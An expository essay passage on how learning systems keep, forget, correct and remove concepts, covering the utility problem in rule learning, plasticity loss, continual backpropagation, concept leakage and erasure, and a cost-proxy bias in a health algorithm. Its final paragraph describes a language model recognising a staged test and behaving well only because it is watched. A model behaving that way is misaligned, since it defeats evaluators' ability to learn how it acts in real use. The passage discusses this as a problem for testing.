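Suppose a rule applies in 5 per cent of problems and saves 40 milliseconds each time, but checking whether it applies takes 3 milliseconds on every problem. The rule saves an average of 2 milliseconds per problem and takes 3 to check, so its utility is −1 millisecond and the program should drop it. If the same rule applied in 10 per cent of problems, its utility would be +1 millisecond and the program should keep it. The break-even point is 7.5 per cent. The rule is equally correct in both cases, so correctness is not enough reason to keep it.

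PRODIGY monitored its rules while it solved problems and discarded those that took more time than they seemed to save. *Learning Search Control Knowledge* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), a review of Minton's 1988 book of the same name, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 per cent of the rules it generated. These rules let it solve problems two to three times as fast in all three domains that Minton tested, nearly matching hand-written rules. Discarding rules and rewriting them so that they took less time to check were both critical to this result.

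A growing library can outweigh even a large saving. Francis and Ram (1994), in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, work out when this happens. Let C be the number of states a planner examines without rules, C′ the smaller number it examines with them, R₀ the time it takes to look up the possible actions in each state, and R the time it takes to check all the rules there. The rules make the planner slower when

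(C − C′)R₀ < C′R

For example, suppose that rules cut a planner's search from 1,000 states to 100, and that looking up the actions takes 1 millisecond per state. The rules then save 900 milliseconds, before counting the time to check them. If each rule takes 0.1 milliseconds to check at each state, checking 90 rules cancels the saving. With 200 rules, the planner needs 2,100 milliseconds, compared with 1,000 without rules. New rules could shorten the search further, but never below the number of steps in the solution, while the checking time can grow without limit.

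The result depends on how the system searches what it has stored. Francis and Ram compare rule-based planners with programs that retrieve a solution to a similar past problem and adapt it. Such a program searches its library once per problem, whereas a planner checks its rules in every state. With the same figures, the program could store 9,000 cases before searching them cancelled out the savings. An index or parallel hardware could raise the limit for either kind of system.

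Agents built on language models face a similar choice with their stored skills. In the *SEAR* study of robot programming, most stored skills went unused. Suppose a library has 500 skills, each with a 40-token description. If the agent's prompt includes every description, the agent processes 20,000 extra tokens at each step. If it instead searches the library once per task and reads only the ten closest descriptions, it processes 400. An agent that searches has less reason to delete skills, but near-duplicates may still push a useful skill out of the top ten, which would be a reason to merge them.

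Unwanted knowledge can also cause problems other than delay. Holder (1990), in *The General Utility Problem in Machine Learning*, notes that uncontrolled learning may produce inaccurate knowledge in programs that learn from examples.

### Rules that do the same job

The formula treats each rule as if it were the only one. Suppose two rules steer a planner away from the same dead end. Each saves 40 milliseconds in 10 per cent of problems and takes 3 milliseconds to check. Either rule alone saves an average of 4 milliseconds per problem, so its utility is +1 millisecond. Together they also save an average of 4 milliseconds, because the planner can avoid the dead end only once, but they take 6 milliseconds to check. The pair therefore has a utility of −2 milliseconds, but a program that credits each rule with the full saving would keep both.

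With both rules in place, removing either one saves 3 milliseconds and loses nothing. Removing both at once would be a new mistake, because each rule becomes worth keeping once the other is gone. A concept's utility therefore depends on which other concepts the system has, so the system should reassess the remaining concepts after each deletion.

Gratch and DeJong (1992) found in *COMPOSER* that PRODIGY made mistakes of this kind. It directly measured the time spent checking a rule, but used a single example to estimate how much time the rule saved, and ignored interactions between rules. As a result, the rules it learned could together make the planner up to ten times slower than before learning.

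Their own program, COMPOSER, tests candidate rules without acting on them. While the planner solves a problem, COMPOSER records which parts of the search each candidate would have avoided and how long it took to check the candidate. It adopts a rule only when the evidence for a benefit reaches a chosen level of statistical confidence (90 per cent in the experiments). It then discards its statistics on the remaining candidates, because they were collected from a planner without the new rule.

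Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with four other methods in three domains, using 100 training problems in each. COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in all three, in one case by adopting no rules. But it learns more slowly, because during training the planner spends time checking candidate rules without benefiting from them.

### Forgetting in logic programming

Unnecessary concepts also make the search for new ones harder, as in DreamCoder. *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs* (Cropper, 2019) studied this in inductive logic programming, where a system searches for a short logic program that fits some examples. Given the relation "parent" and some examples of grandparents, the system might learn that A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of some C and C is a parent of B. It can then use "grandparent" as a building block in later programs.

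The system builds each rule, or clause, from a template. If it has *m* templates with at most *j* conditions each, and *p* concepts to fill them with, the number of possible programs with *n* clauses is at most

(m · p^(j+1))ⁿ

If the system discards only concepts it does not need and keeps a share *r* of its vocabulary, the number of possible programs with *n* clauses and *j* conditions per clause is multiplied by r^((j+1)n). For programs of three clauses with two conditions each, discarding half the vocabulary leaves 1/512 of the possibilities. Cropper also proves that finding the best set to discard is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do it in every case.

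Cropper uses the term "catastrophic remembering" for the opposite of neural networks' tendency to lose what they have learned. His system, Forgetgol, has two ways of forgetting. The syntactic method replaces invented concepts with their definitions, keeps one copy of any programs that turn out to be identical, and removes the names of the others from the list of building blocks. The statistical method counts the existing clauses that use a concept to estimate how likely the system is to reuse it, then compares the expected length of the search with and without that concept.

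Cropper tested both on up to 20,000 tasks. In one set, a robot had to move itself and a ball around a six-by-six grid. A system that remembered everything solved less than 1 per cent fewer tasks than one that forgot duplicates, but took twice as long to learn. In the other set, which involved building Lego structures, the system that remembered everything got much worse after 12,000 tasks. With 20,000 tasks it solved only about 80 per cent, while the system that forgot duplicates solved all of them and learned three times as fast.

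The statistical method was hardly better than remembering everything, because it rarely forgot anything. With four templates, 1,000 concepts and a target program of three clauses with two conditions each, an extra concept lengthens the search by about 0.9 per cent if it is irrelevant. If it can replace one of the clauses, it makes the search about four billion times shorter. On these figures, a concept is worth keeping if the system has a 1 per cent chance of reusing it.

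Cropper's experiments are therefore good evidence that forgetting can help, but the successful method removed duplicates without estimating how useful each program was. If no two programs had the same definition, it would forget nothing. The experiments also covered only two domains and did not test whether forgetting made the learned programs more or less accurate on new cases.

### Networks that stop learning

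A neural network has a fixed number of units, so new concepts have to use units that already have a role or have fallen out of use. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary training gradually makes units harder to reuse. They gave a network a long series of tasks using photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In each task, the network had to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 pictures and then classified 200 new ones.

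The preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) reports that a network trained on a series of tasks got worse at learning new ones, even though the tasks did not get harder. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. By then it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers in which to form its own concepts.

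This loss of plasticity is not catastrophic forgetting of old tasks, since each measurement concerned a task that the network had just trained on.

As the decline went on, the weights grew larger, the units became more alike, and more and more units died, meaning that they output zero for every input. Training can adjust a unit only through its effect on the output, so a dead unit isn't adjusted and tends to stay dead. In one experiment with handwritten digits, up to 25 per cent of units were dead after 800 tasks. New features replaced the ones that faded in Pythia, but dead units are not replaced.

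In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five classes of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first, the earlier training helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to do worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

The effect was stronger in a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by trial and error. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. The floor and the task had not changed, but as the robot changed how it moved, it encountered different situations, so its network had to keep adapting.

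Some standard techniques, including the training algorithm Adam, made the loss of plasticity worse. A penalty on large weights often reduced it. The same kind of penalty favours general solutions over memorised ones in grokking, though here it helps because small weights are easier to change.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, called continual backpropagation, adds a deletion rule to ordinary training. Each unit gets a utility score, which the algorithm updates as follows:

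u ← η · u + (1 − η) · |h| · Σₖ |wₖ|

Here h is the unit's current output, the wₖ are the weights that connect it to the units in the next layer, and η is 0.99. The score is a running average of how strongly the unit affects the next layer. If a unit has an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1, its current contribution is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.35. If its previous score was 0.2, the new score is 0.2015.

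After each ordinary training update, the algorithm does the following in each layer:

1. It adds one to the age of every unit and updates the scores.
2. It sets aside units younger than a threshold, which was 100 updates in the ImageNet experiment and 1,000 in the experiment with a growing number of classes.
3. It multiplies the number of remaining units by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running count.
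4. When the count passes one, it resets the unit with the lowest score and subtracts one from the count.

A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, so that it responds to something different. Its outgoing weights are set to zero, so adding it does not change the network's answers. But this also gives the new unit a score of zero, and without the age threshold it would be reset next.

Replacement is slow. In the experiment with a growing number of classes, the replacement rate was 0.00001 per update, so a layer of 512 units replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

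In the ImageNet experiment, the network with continual backpropagation did better on the 5,000th task than on the first. In the experiment with a growing number of classes, the loss of plasticity disappeared and almost no units died. The simulated robot kept improving throughout, but the researchers also used a slight penalty on large weights, because without it the method's performance depended heavily on the settings.

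These results show that replacing a few little-used units can keep a network able to learn. They are weaker evidence that the score measures usefulness accurately. Dead units, one of the main problems, have a score of zero and are replaced first, so even a rough score would deal with them.

### Better measures of usefulness

A unit can have large outgoing weights and still be of no use. A unit that outputs 5 for every input has a high score, but its output carries no information about the input, so a constant could replace it. Two units can also both score highly but cancel each other out, so that removing the pair would change nothing. A unit with a small effect, however, may change the result in close cases.

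The preprint used a longer formula that deals with the first of these problems:

y = |h − f| · Σₖ |wₖ| / Σⱼ |vⱼ|

where f is the unit's average output and the vⱼ are its incoming weights. A unit with constant output now scores zero. Dividing by the incoming weights favours units that can change quickly, so the score mixes a unit's present contribution with its ability to learn something else. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that their measure is a heuristic and does not consider how a unit affects the function the whole network computes.

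Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, measure that effect directly. They define the utility of a weight as the amount by which the network's error would rise if the weight were zero:

U = L(without the weight) − L(with the weight)

This is an ablation of a single weight, with the training objective as the stated purpose. To compute it exactly, one would have to run the network once more for every weight, which is impractical. Elsayed and Mahmood therefore estimate it from the slope g and the curvature c of the error with respect to the weight w:

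U ≈ −g · w + ½ · c · w²

If a weight w is 0.5, the slope g is −0.2 and the curvature c is 1.6, removing the weight would raise the error by about 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A weight of 2 has a utility of about zero if the slope and curvature are both zero, because changing it makes no difference to the error. The estimate therefore distinguishes a weight's importance from its size. It can be inaccurate for large weights, because it extrapolates from how the error behaves near the weight's current value. Elsayed and Mahmood define a similar measure for whole features.

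Their method does not delete anything outright. It changes every weight according to its utility:

w ← w − α(g + ξ)(1 − Ū)

where α is the step size, ξ is random noise and Ū is the utility rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The more useful a weight is, the less it changes. Less useful weights receive larger corrections and more noise, which gives them a chance to become useful for something else.

In practice, the method only partly protects useful weights. Elsayed and Mahmood divide each utility by the largest one, then apply an S-shaped function that turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into about 0.73. The most useful weight therefore still moves by about 27 per cent of the full step, compared with 50 per cent for a weight of no use. They report that the method matched or outperformed the alternatives on all their problems, and that networks using it kept improving over hundreds of task changes.

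### Sutton's OaK proposal

In 2025, Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, proposed a design for a complete agent that would continually create concepts and discard the less useful ones. He calls it OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving that an agent can follow over many steps, such as walking to a door.

The agent would first generate new features of its situation, rank them by how useful they are, and turn the highest-ranked ones into subproblems. If "the door is open" ranked highly, for example, the agent would set itself the problem of getting the door open without giving up too much reward. It would learn an option that solves this problem, then learn to predict what happens when it follows the option, and use the predictions to plan. Features that led to useful plans would rise in the ranking, and the agent could replace those that did not.

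Some parts of this cycle exist. Continual backpropagation generates and replaces units, and researchers have shown in small simulated environments that an agent can learn options for subproblems based on features that people supply. The complete cycle, in which the agent finds its own features and improves them through planning, had not yet been built when Sutton presented it. It depends on networks that keep learning reliably, and the plasticity experiments suggest that networks trained with standard methods do not.

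OaK would also make usefulness harder to measure. A feature might be valuable only because it leads to a subproblem, which leads to an option that the agent needs in a plan much later. If the agent deleted the feature before then, it would never find out that the feature was valuable.

### Concepts needed rarely or later

All these methods estimate a concept's future value from its past or present effects. Minton's formula can keep a rarely used concept if it saves enough time when it applies. A rule that applies in one problem in 1,000 but then saves 10 seconds saves an average of 10 milliseconds per problem, so it is worth keeping if checking it takes 3 milliseconds. But in a trial of 100 problems, there is a 90 per cent chance that the rule never applies. The program would then record only the time spent checking the rule, and would drop it. A trial would need about 3,000 problems to have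 a 95 per cent chance of including one where the rule applies.

A longer trial does not help if the problems change. A delivery robot that learns to recognise ice in winter may not need the concept for the next eight months, so a trial in July would favour deleting it. Cropper suggests that a system could gradually forget programs it has not used recently, which would help it move from robot tasks to Lego tasks. But the same rule would harm a system that later had to return to robot tasks.

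In continual backpropagation, an inactive unit's score halves about every 69 updates. Each ImageNet task lasts 3,000 updates, so a whisker detector that was essential for recognising cats, but stays inactive while the network learns about stop signs and buses, would end the task with less than a trillionth of its score. The low replacement rate may keep it from being replaced for a while, but its past usefulness no longer protects it. Dohare and colleagues designed the method to help networks find new useful information, and did not aim to solve the problem of remembering old information.

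Ordinary training can destroy such a concept even without a deletion rule. In catastrophic forgetting, training on a new task changes weights that the old task also uses, and without examples of the old task, no error pushes them back. Elsayed and Mahmood demonstrated this with handwritten characters whose labels changed from task to task. The features for recognising the shapes remained fully reusable, so a network that kept them should have learned each new set of labels faster. A network trained with Adam hardly improved, which suggests that it kept losing the features and learning them again.

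Protecting useful weights should help with this, but the method has to identify which weights will be useful. Elsayed and Mahmood say that a weight's utility should ideally account for future error as well, but that a system can assess only the error at the current step. If the current examples contain no cats, removing a weight that matters only for cats doesn't change the current error, so the weight's measured utility is zero. Replaying stored examples of cats would show that the weight is useful, but some systems can't store examples because of memory limits or privacy.

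New concepts have the same problem for a different reason. A unit that continual backpropagation has just reset scores zero because the network has not yet learned to use it. The age threshold protects the unit without any evidence that it will become useful. This is reasonable for a short time, since otherwise new units would be removed before the network could learn to use them, but a concept that takes longer than the threshold to become useful may still be lost. Old concepts that are out of use get no such protection, even though they were useful before.

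A system should be more cautious about deleting a concept when it can't easily undo the deletion. Forgetgol removes a concept's name from the list of building blocks but keeps its definition, so earlier programs that rely on the concept still work and the system could put the name back. Continual backpropagation overwrites the weights of the unit it replaces. Engineers could save a checkpoint first, but copying one old unit back into the network might not restore the concept, because the layers around it may have changed since.

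## How people correct or remove concepts in a trained model

People may want to change a concept even when it helps the system. The tarmac feature lowers a network's error on photographs of cars, so a rule that deletes concepts of low utility would keep it, but an engineer may want to remove it before the network is given a photograph of a car in a field. How easily she can do so depends on how the system stores its concepts. In some models she can edit a list, but in an ordinary network she first has to find the concept among millions of weights.

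### Models with a readable concept layer

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), an encoder g turns the input x into scores for a list of designed concepts, and a second part f predicts the label from those scores:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

To train this kind of model, engineers need examples that people have annotated with both the label and the concepts present. Suppose a model recognises vehicles from the concepts "wheels", "windows" and "wings". It mistakes a car with a surfboard on its roof for an aeroplane, and the user sees that it scored "wings" at 0.9. She sets the score to 0, and the model uses the corrected score to give a new answer. This corrects only that case, and engineers would have to retrain the encoder, which scores the concepts, to correct the concept itself.

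The model in *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) forms its own concepts from unlabelled pictures but still keeps them in a list. Its encoder learns to reconstruct pictures, and gives each object a set of numbers divided into blocks, which tend to hold separate properties such as colour or shape. The model then clusters the contents of each block, numbers the clusters and stores typical examples of each. To describe a new object, it finds the closest stored example in each block and outputs that example's number. People can revise these concepts in four ways:

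- They can merge two concepts. If numbers 3 and 7 in a block both turn out to mean purple, the user changes every 7 to a 3.
- They can delete one misplaced example, or every example of a concept.
- They can add examples to an existing concept, or store them under a new number.
- They can train the encoder further if the blocks themselves mix up properties.

The first three leave the encoder as it is. After a concept is deleted, the model still classifies the objects it covered, because it always picks the closest remaining example. If a purple ball is at a distance of 1 from the stored purple example, 3 from the blue one and 5 from the red one, deleting "purple" makes the model label the ball blue.

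The researchers tested revisions on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of coloured shapes replace the digits. Small flaws in the concepts matter a great deal because one misread picture can make a puzzle unsolvable. If a puzzle has 30 pictures and a model reads each correctly 98 per cent of the time, it gets all of them right only about 55 per cent of the time. With ten example pictures per digit, the unrevised concepts were good enough to solve about half the puzzles. Merging and deleting concepts based on simulated human feedback improved the results, particularly when there were few examples. Feedback from GPT-4 also helped when there were few examples, but it made the results worse when there were more, because GPT-4 described objects inconsistently and the revisions merged or removed too many concepts.

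In another test, the colour grey was a misleading clue in the training pictures. Setting the grey concepts to zero reduced the model's reliance on this clue more than training the classifier to ignore it did. But for one class of pictures, the researchers listed four concepts involving grey, each in a different block. One of them also covered red objects, so removing all four would change how the model represented some red objects.

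### Leakage

Editing a concept layer gives people little control if other information also passes through it, a problem researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that had to predict whether a person was male and encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Leakage is possible because a score can carry more information than whether the concept applies. Suppose any score above 0.5 counts as "young". The encoder could give young people 0.9 if the team's name is visible and 0.8 if it isn't. Every judgement about age would still be correct, but the difference would also give f information about the team. A user who corrected "young" to 0 would erase that information too, so the answer might change for a reason unrelated to age.

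*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f as one remedy, so that 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage still happens with two-valued concepts, though it is weaker. For instance, the encoder's pattern of errors can carry information.

Some models are designed to let information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains that their second part also receives an unrestricted representation of the input, and that they can become much less accurate with the listed concepts alone. The bypass makes sense when the list is incomplete, but it limits what a user can achieve by correcting a concept.

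A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more information predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do. Leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two variants, and 0.002 for a third. The third variant predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so it can do so without any extra information in its concept scores. These figures come from a single training run.

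Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so engineers have to look for it separately. They can test for it by giving f only concepts that should be irrelevant to the task. If "young" is unrelated to sex in the data and f can still predict sex from the "young" score, that score must contain information besides age.

### Erasing a concept from an ordinary network

Engineers can alter an ordinary network's internal activity, even though the network has no list of concepts to edit. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a way to erase a concept from that activity while changing it as little as possible. Suppose a language model processes many sentences, some with singular subjects and some with plural. If each sentence's activity is a point in space, the singular sentences form one cloud and the plural sentences another. The paper's main theorem is that no linear classifier can tell singular from plural better than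 by giving every sentence the same answer if and only if the two clouds have the same average position.

If two clouds of points have the same centre, a linear classifier does no better on the usual measures of error than if it gave every point the same score. Its average score for each cloud equals its score for the cloud's centre. Because these measures are convex, scores that vary around this average can't produce a lower expected error than the average score itself.

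To bring the centres together, LEACE slides each point parallel to the line that joins them. The distance depends on how plural the point looks to the best linear predictor, and after the move this predictor gives every point the same score. Suppose there are equally many singular and plural sentences, their centres are at (2, 5) and (6, 5), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. LEACE then sets the first coordinate to 4 for every sentence and leaves the second alone. The general formula is

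r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here W rescales the space so that activity varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which the concept shows up, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. A later layer might rebuild the concept from what is left, so the researchers also apply the method to each layer in turn.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that after the erasure the singular sentences lie at −1 and 1 along some direction, and the plural ones at −3 and 3. Both groups average 0, but a nonlinear classifier, such as a neural network, could still separate them perfectly by squaring the values. Even a linear cut-off at 2 would classify three of the four points correctly, because the guarantee concerns the average of a convex error measure, not the number of correct answers.

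*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee also holds only for the examples used to calculate the erasure, and that the concept can remain visible within subgroups. In one case, a hospital shares a network's representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube. Suppose 80 per cent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 per cent of those without. After erasure, the average positions along one direction might be as follows.

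| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 4 | 10 |
| No collapsed lung | −6 | 0 |
| All patients | 2 | 2 |

The overall averages for patients with and without a tube match, as LEACE requires, but anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can still use this number to guess whether there is a tube. The hospital could instead make the averages match within each diagnosis, for example at 10 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Patients with a tube would then average 8 and the others 2, so the number would again help someone guess who has a tube, even without knowing the diagnosis.

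He and Li's group prove that no erasure can satisfy both requirements and keep a linear signal for the diagnosis. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of patients with a collapsed lung among those with and without a tube, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average positions for the two diagnoses. If the averages match within each diagnosis, the overall gap between patients with and without a tube is

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

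This is zero only if tubes and collapsed lungs are unrelated, or if the diagnosis no longer affects the average. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, information about the erased attribute remained within subgroups in all four image models.

Erasure can also damage concepts that people want to keep. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) finds that a related one-step method degrades concepts correlated with the target, even though its formula includes a term for preserving them. The method minimises the total error, which can still leave a large error on a single concept.

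### Finding the weights behind a concept

LEACE alters activity as it passes through a network. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, look for the part of the weights that holds a concept. They call it an engram, the neuroscientists' term for the physical trace of a memory, and take four criteria from memory research. For the concept of a cat, these are:

1. Specificity: the engram has no effect on pictures of other things.
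2. Reactivation: it reproduces the internal activity that the trained network shows for cats.
3. Sufficiency: inserting it into an untrained network makes that network recognise cats.
4. Necessity: removing it from the trained network stops that network from recognising cats, while other classes are unaffected.

From these criteria they derive a formula for each layer:

W_cat = W Σ_cat (Σ_cat + Σ_other)†

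W is the layer's weights, and † marks a generalised inverse. Σ_cat and Σ_other record how strongly pictures of cats and of other things activate the layer's inputs, and in which combinations. In effect, the formula assigns the engram a share of the weights' effect along each direction of activity, equal to cats' share of the total squared activity in that direction. If the total is 9 for cats and 1 for other pictures, the engram gets 90 per cent. If the totals are 5 and 45, it gets 10 per cent. Subtracting the engram therefore greatly weakens the directions active mostly for cats and slightly weakens the shared ones.

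Removal worked well for image classes. In a network with ten classes, subtracting one class's engram made the network fail on that class and left the others largely intact. In a network with 100 classes, removing one class lowered accuracy on closely related classes, such as other kinds of tree when one kind was removed, by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy on unrelated classes hardly fell.

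Kwon and colleagues also compared edited networks with networks trained from scratch without the class. On a scale where 1 means the two are equally accurate, the edited ten-class network scored 0.984, but only after the researchers searched for the best strength of subtraction. At full strength it scored 0.930, lower than the 0.952 they obtained by training the original network further on the remaining classes.

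They then tried to remove a tenth of the invented facts that a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, had learned. The edited model scored 0.028 for exact recall, on a scale where 0 matches a model that never saw those facts and 1 matches the original model. The best of eight slower methods scored 0.095. But statistical tests could detect that the model had once seen the facts more easily after this edit than after the best slower methods.

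These experiments are good evidence that a network needs a concept's engram to use the concept, but much weaker evidence that the engram is enough. Kwon and colleagues come closest to inserting a concept with a network that reconstructs faces, where adding more of the engram for an attribute such as glasses made the attribute stronger. That network had already learned about glasses, so it remains to be shown that an engram can give a concept to a network that lacks it. The method also needs examples of the concept, so it cannot remove a concept if people cannot identify examples of it. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an engram is a separable part of the finished network and may not match what training on cats originally changed.

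### Whether removal lasts

Kwon and colleagues did not train their edited networks further to see whether the removed concept returned, but their measurements after the edit suggest how it could. A network may stop giving a label while still separating the relevant cases internally. To test for this, they measured how distinct the removed class remained in the network's internal activity, with 1 meaning completely distinct. A network trained from scratch without the class scored 0.41, presumably because unfamiliar pictures look somewhat different anyway.

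One existing removal method trains the network to give random wrong labels to the unwanted class. It scored well on the scale that compares accuracy, at 0.916. But the removed class scored 0.996 internally, so the network had kept the distinction and changed only how it used it, as Luo and colleagues' models did with their dropped synonyms. A little training with the correct labels would probably restore the old answers. Subtracting an engram at full strength lowered the internal score to 0.38, but the strength that gave the best accuracy left it at 0.61. Engineers who judge a removal only by the network's answers may therefore choose a setting that leaves more of the concept in place.

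A network can regain a concept from new examples even if the removal worked, because any capable network could learn the concept from those examples. Engineers therefore need to compare the edited network with one that never had the concept. If the comparison network needs 1,000 pictures of cats to reach 90 per cent accuracy and the edited network needs 50, the removal left most of the concept behind. If the edited network regained the concept after training on material without any cats, that would be even stronger evidence that the removal failed, because the network could not have learned the concept from that material.

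### When the data keep teaching the concept

Even a complete removal may not last if the network goes on learning from the same kind of data. Neufeld (2024), in *Engineering Social Concepts*, discusses a similar problem for people who want to change everyday concepts of social groups. Her main illustration is "pit bull", and the argument that such efforts must fail runs as follows:

1. A person's concept of something is the information about it that she retrieves by default.
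2. Concepts give people a lot of information for little effort, and they do so by tracking which features occur together in experience. This premise comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch.
3. News reports and other sources keep pairing pit bulls with aggression.
4. Therefore, if campaigners persuaded people to associate pit bulls with friendliness, the concept would soon revert.

On this argument, campaigners should try to change the world rather than concepts. Neufeld thinks this conclusion follows from the dominant psychological view of concepts, but she rejects it because she thinks that view is incomplete.

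The argument applies to people but not to a network whose weights are fixed. Reports about pit bulls may affect such a network's answers within a conversation, but they do not undo an edit to its weights. The argument applies again once training resumes, or if the system never stops learning. Suppose COBWEB, which stores its concepts as counts, has recorded 100 pit bulls, 30 of them aggressive, and an engineer changes the 30 to 5. If it then records 900 more, 30 per cent of them aggressive, its counts will show 275 aggressive pit bulls out of 1,000, or 27.5 per cent.

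Engineers can also change the training data by leaving out some reports of attacks or adding reports of friendly dogs. But the network may still learn the pattern from texts about muzzles or insurance premiums. And if the pattern is real, a network trained on the altered data will be worse at predicting which dogs bite. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the network is for.

Neufeld replies that concepts also contain beliefs about causes. In an experiment by Frank Keil, children and adults heard about a horse that doctors had altered until it looked and behaved exactly like a zebra. They still judged it to be a horse, so they were not simply matching features. Likewise, two people can agree about how often pit bulls attack but disagree about whether the breed or the owners are responsible.

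Suppose irresponsible people own 60 per cent of pit bulls and 20 per cent of Labradors. Ten per cent of their dogs bite someone, compared with 1 per cent of other dogs, whatever the breed. Then 6.4 per cent of pit bulls and 2.8 per cent of Labradors bite someone. People who blame the breed and people who blame the owners can both accept these figures. Campaigners who want people to blame the owners instead of the breed can point out that the difference disappears among dogs with the same kind of owner. The new concept can last because everyday experience doesn't contradict it. In practice, it favours rules for owners over a ban on the breed.

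Neufeld adds that changing the world may not be enough unless people also change the concept. People who believe that men are more likely to be naturally brilliant can attribute women's academic success to hard work, and so keep the belief even as the statistics improve.

This reply works for people but applies less well to language models. A language model learns about dogs from what people write, and people write about causes as well as bites. If most texts blame the breed, that explanation is also a statistical pattern in the data, and further training on those texts will push a corrected model back towards it. Engineers would then have to add texts that support the other explanation. A small number might be enough at first, as it was when Hao and Ho changed what "I" covers. If the texts favour neither explanation, training will neither reverse nor reinforce the correction, which may then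 drift as the dropped synonyms did.

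## Whether usefulness is enough to justify a concept

Engineers sometimes remove a concept that lowers a network's error, so they must be judging it by something besides its usefulness in training. Someone could object that a concept that works needs no further defence. The argument behind this objection is simple:

1. Concepts are tools.
2. A tool is justified if it serves its purpose well.
3. Training keeps the concepts that serve the training objective.
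4. Therefore, the concepts of a trained system are justified.

Most standards that philosophers have proposed, including Carnap's, fit the first premise. A realist will add that a concept should describe the world correctly, but she can treat correct description as one of the purposes the concept has to serve.

The second premise is doubtful, because a tool can serve its purpose well and still harm people who never use it. From the 1920s, oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. The lead worked well and cost little, but it poisoned people who had never driven a car. If a tool works, that is a reason to use it, but other reasons can outweigh that one.

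The third premise is only roughly true. A network that stops training early may keep memorised answers because it learned them quickly, and it may contain a detector that later layers no longer use. Training also changes the weights in small steps, so it may never reach a much better concept.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a tool's purpose can differ from a training objective. The argument also needs the assumption that whatever lowers the training error does what people want from the system in the cases where they will use it.

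### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to give each patient a risk score. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th.

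"High-risk patient" is a concept here because the algorithm applies it to new patients and the hospital acts on it. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost. Cost was a convenient proxy target, a quantity that a system learns to predict in place of the one people care about. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarises a person's needs efficiently, is available in many data sets and requires no cleaning.

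The algorithm met its objective, in that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5 per cent they were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score.

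The explanation is that about $1,801 less per year was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but a patient may still struggle to get time off work or to reach a clinic, or may have reason to distrust doctors. If two people are equally ill and one of them can't get to the clinic, that person costs less, receives a lower score and is less likely to be offered help.

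To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

More data or a larger model would not have solved the problem, because either would only have made the predictions of cost more accurate. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the researchers accept that predicting cost was reasonable for that purpose. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on ordinary appointments, so avoidable costs would have been a better target than total costs even if saving money were the only goal.

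### A concept of being tested

The health algorithm's concept was a poor guide to who needed care, but an accurate concept can also interfere with what people are trying to do. Developers often test a language model by staging a chance to misbehave, such as a set of office emails that would let the model delete evidence against itself. A model that represents this situation as a test is right, but if it behaves well only for that reason, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in real use.

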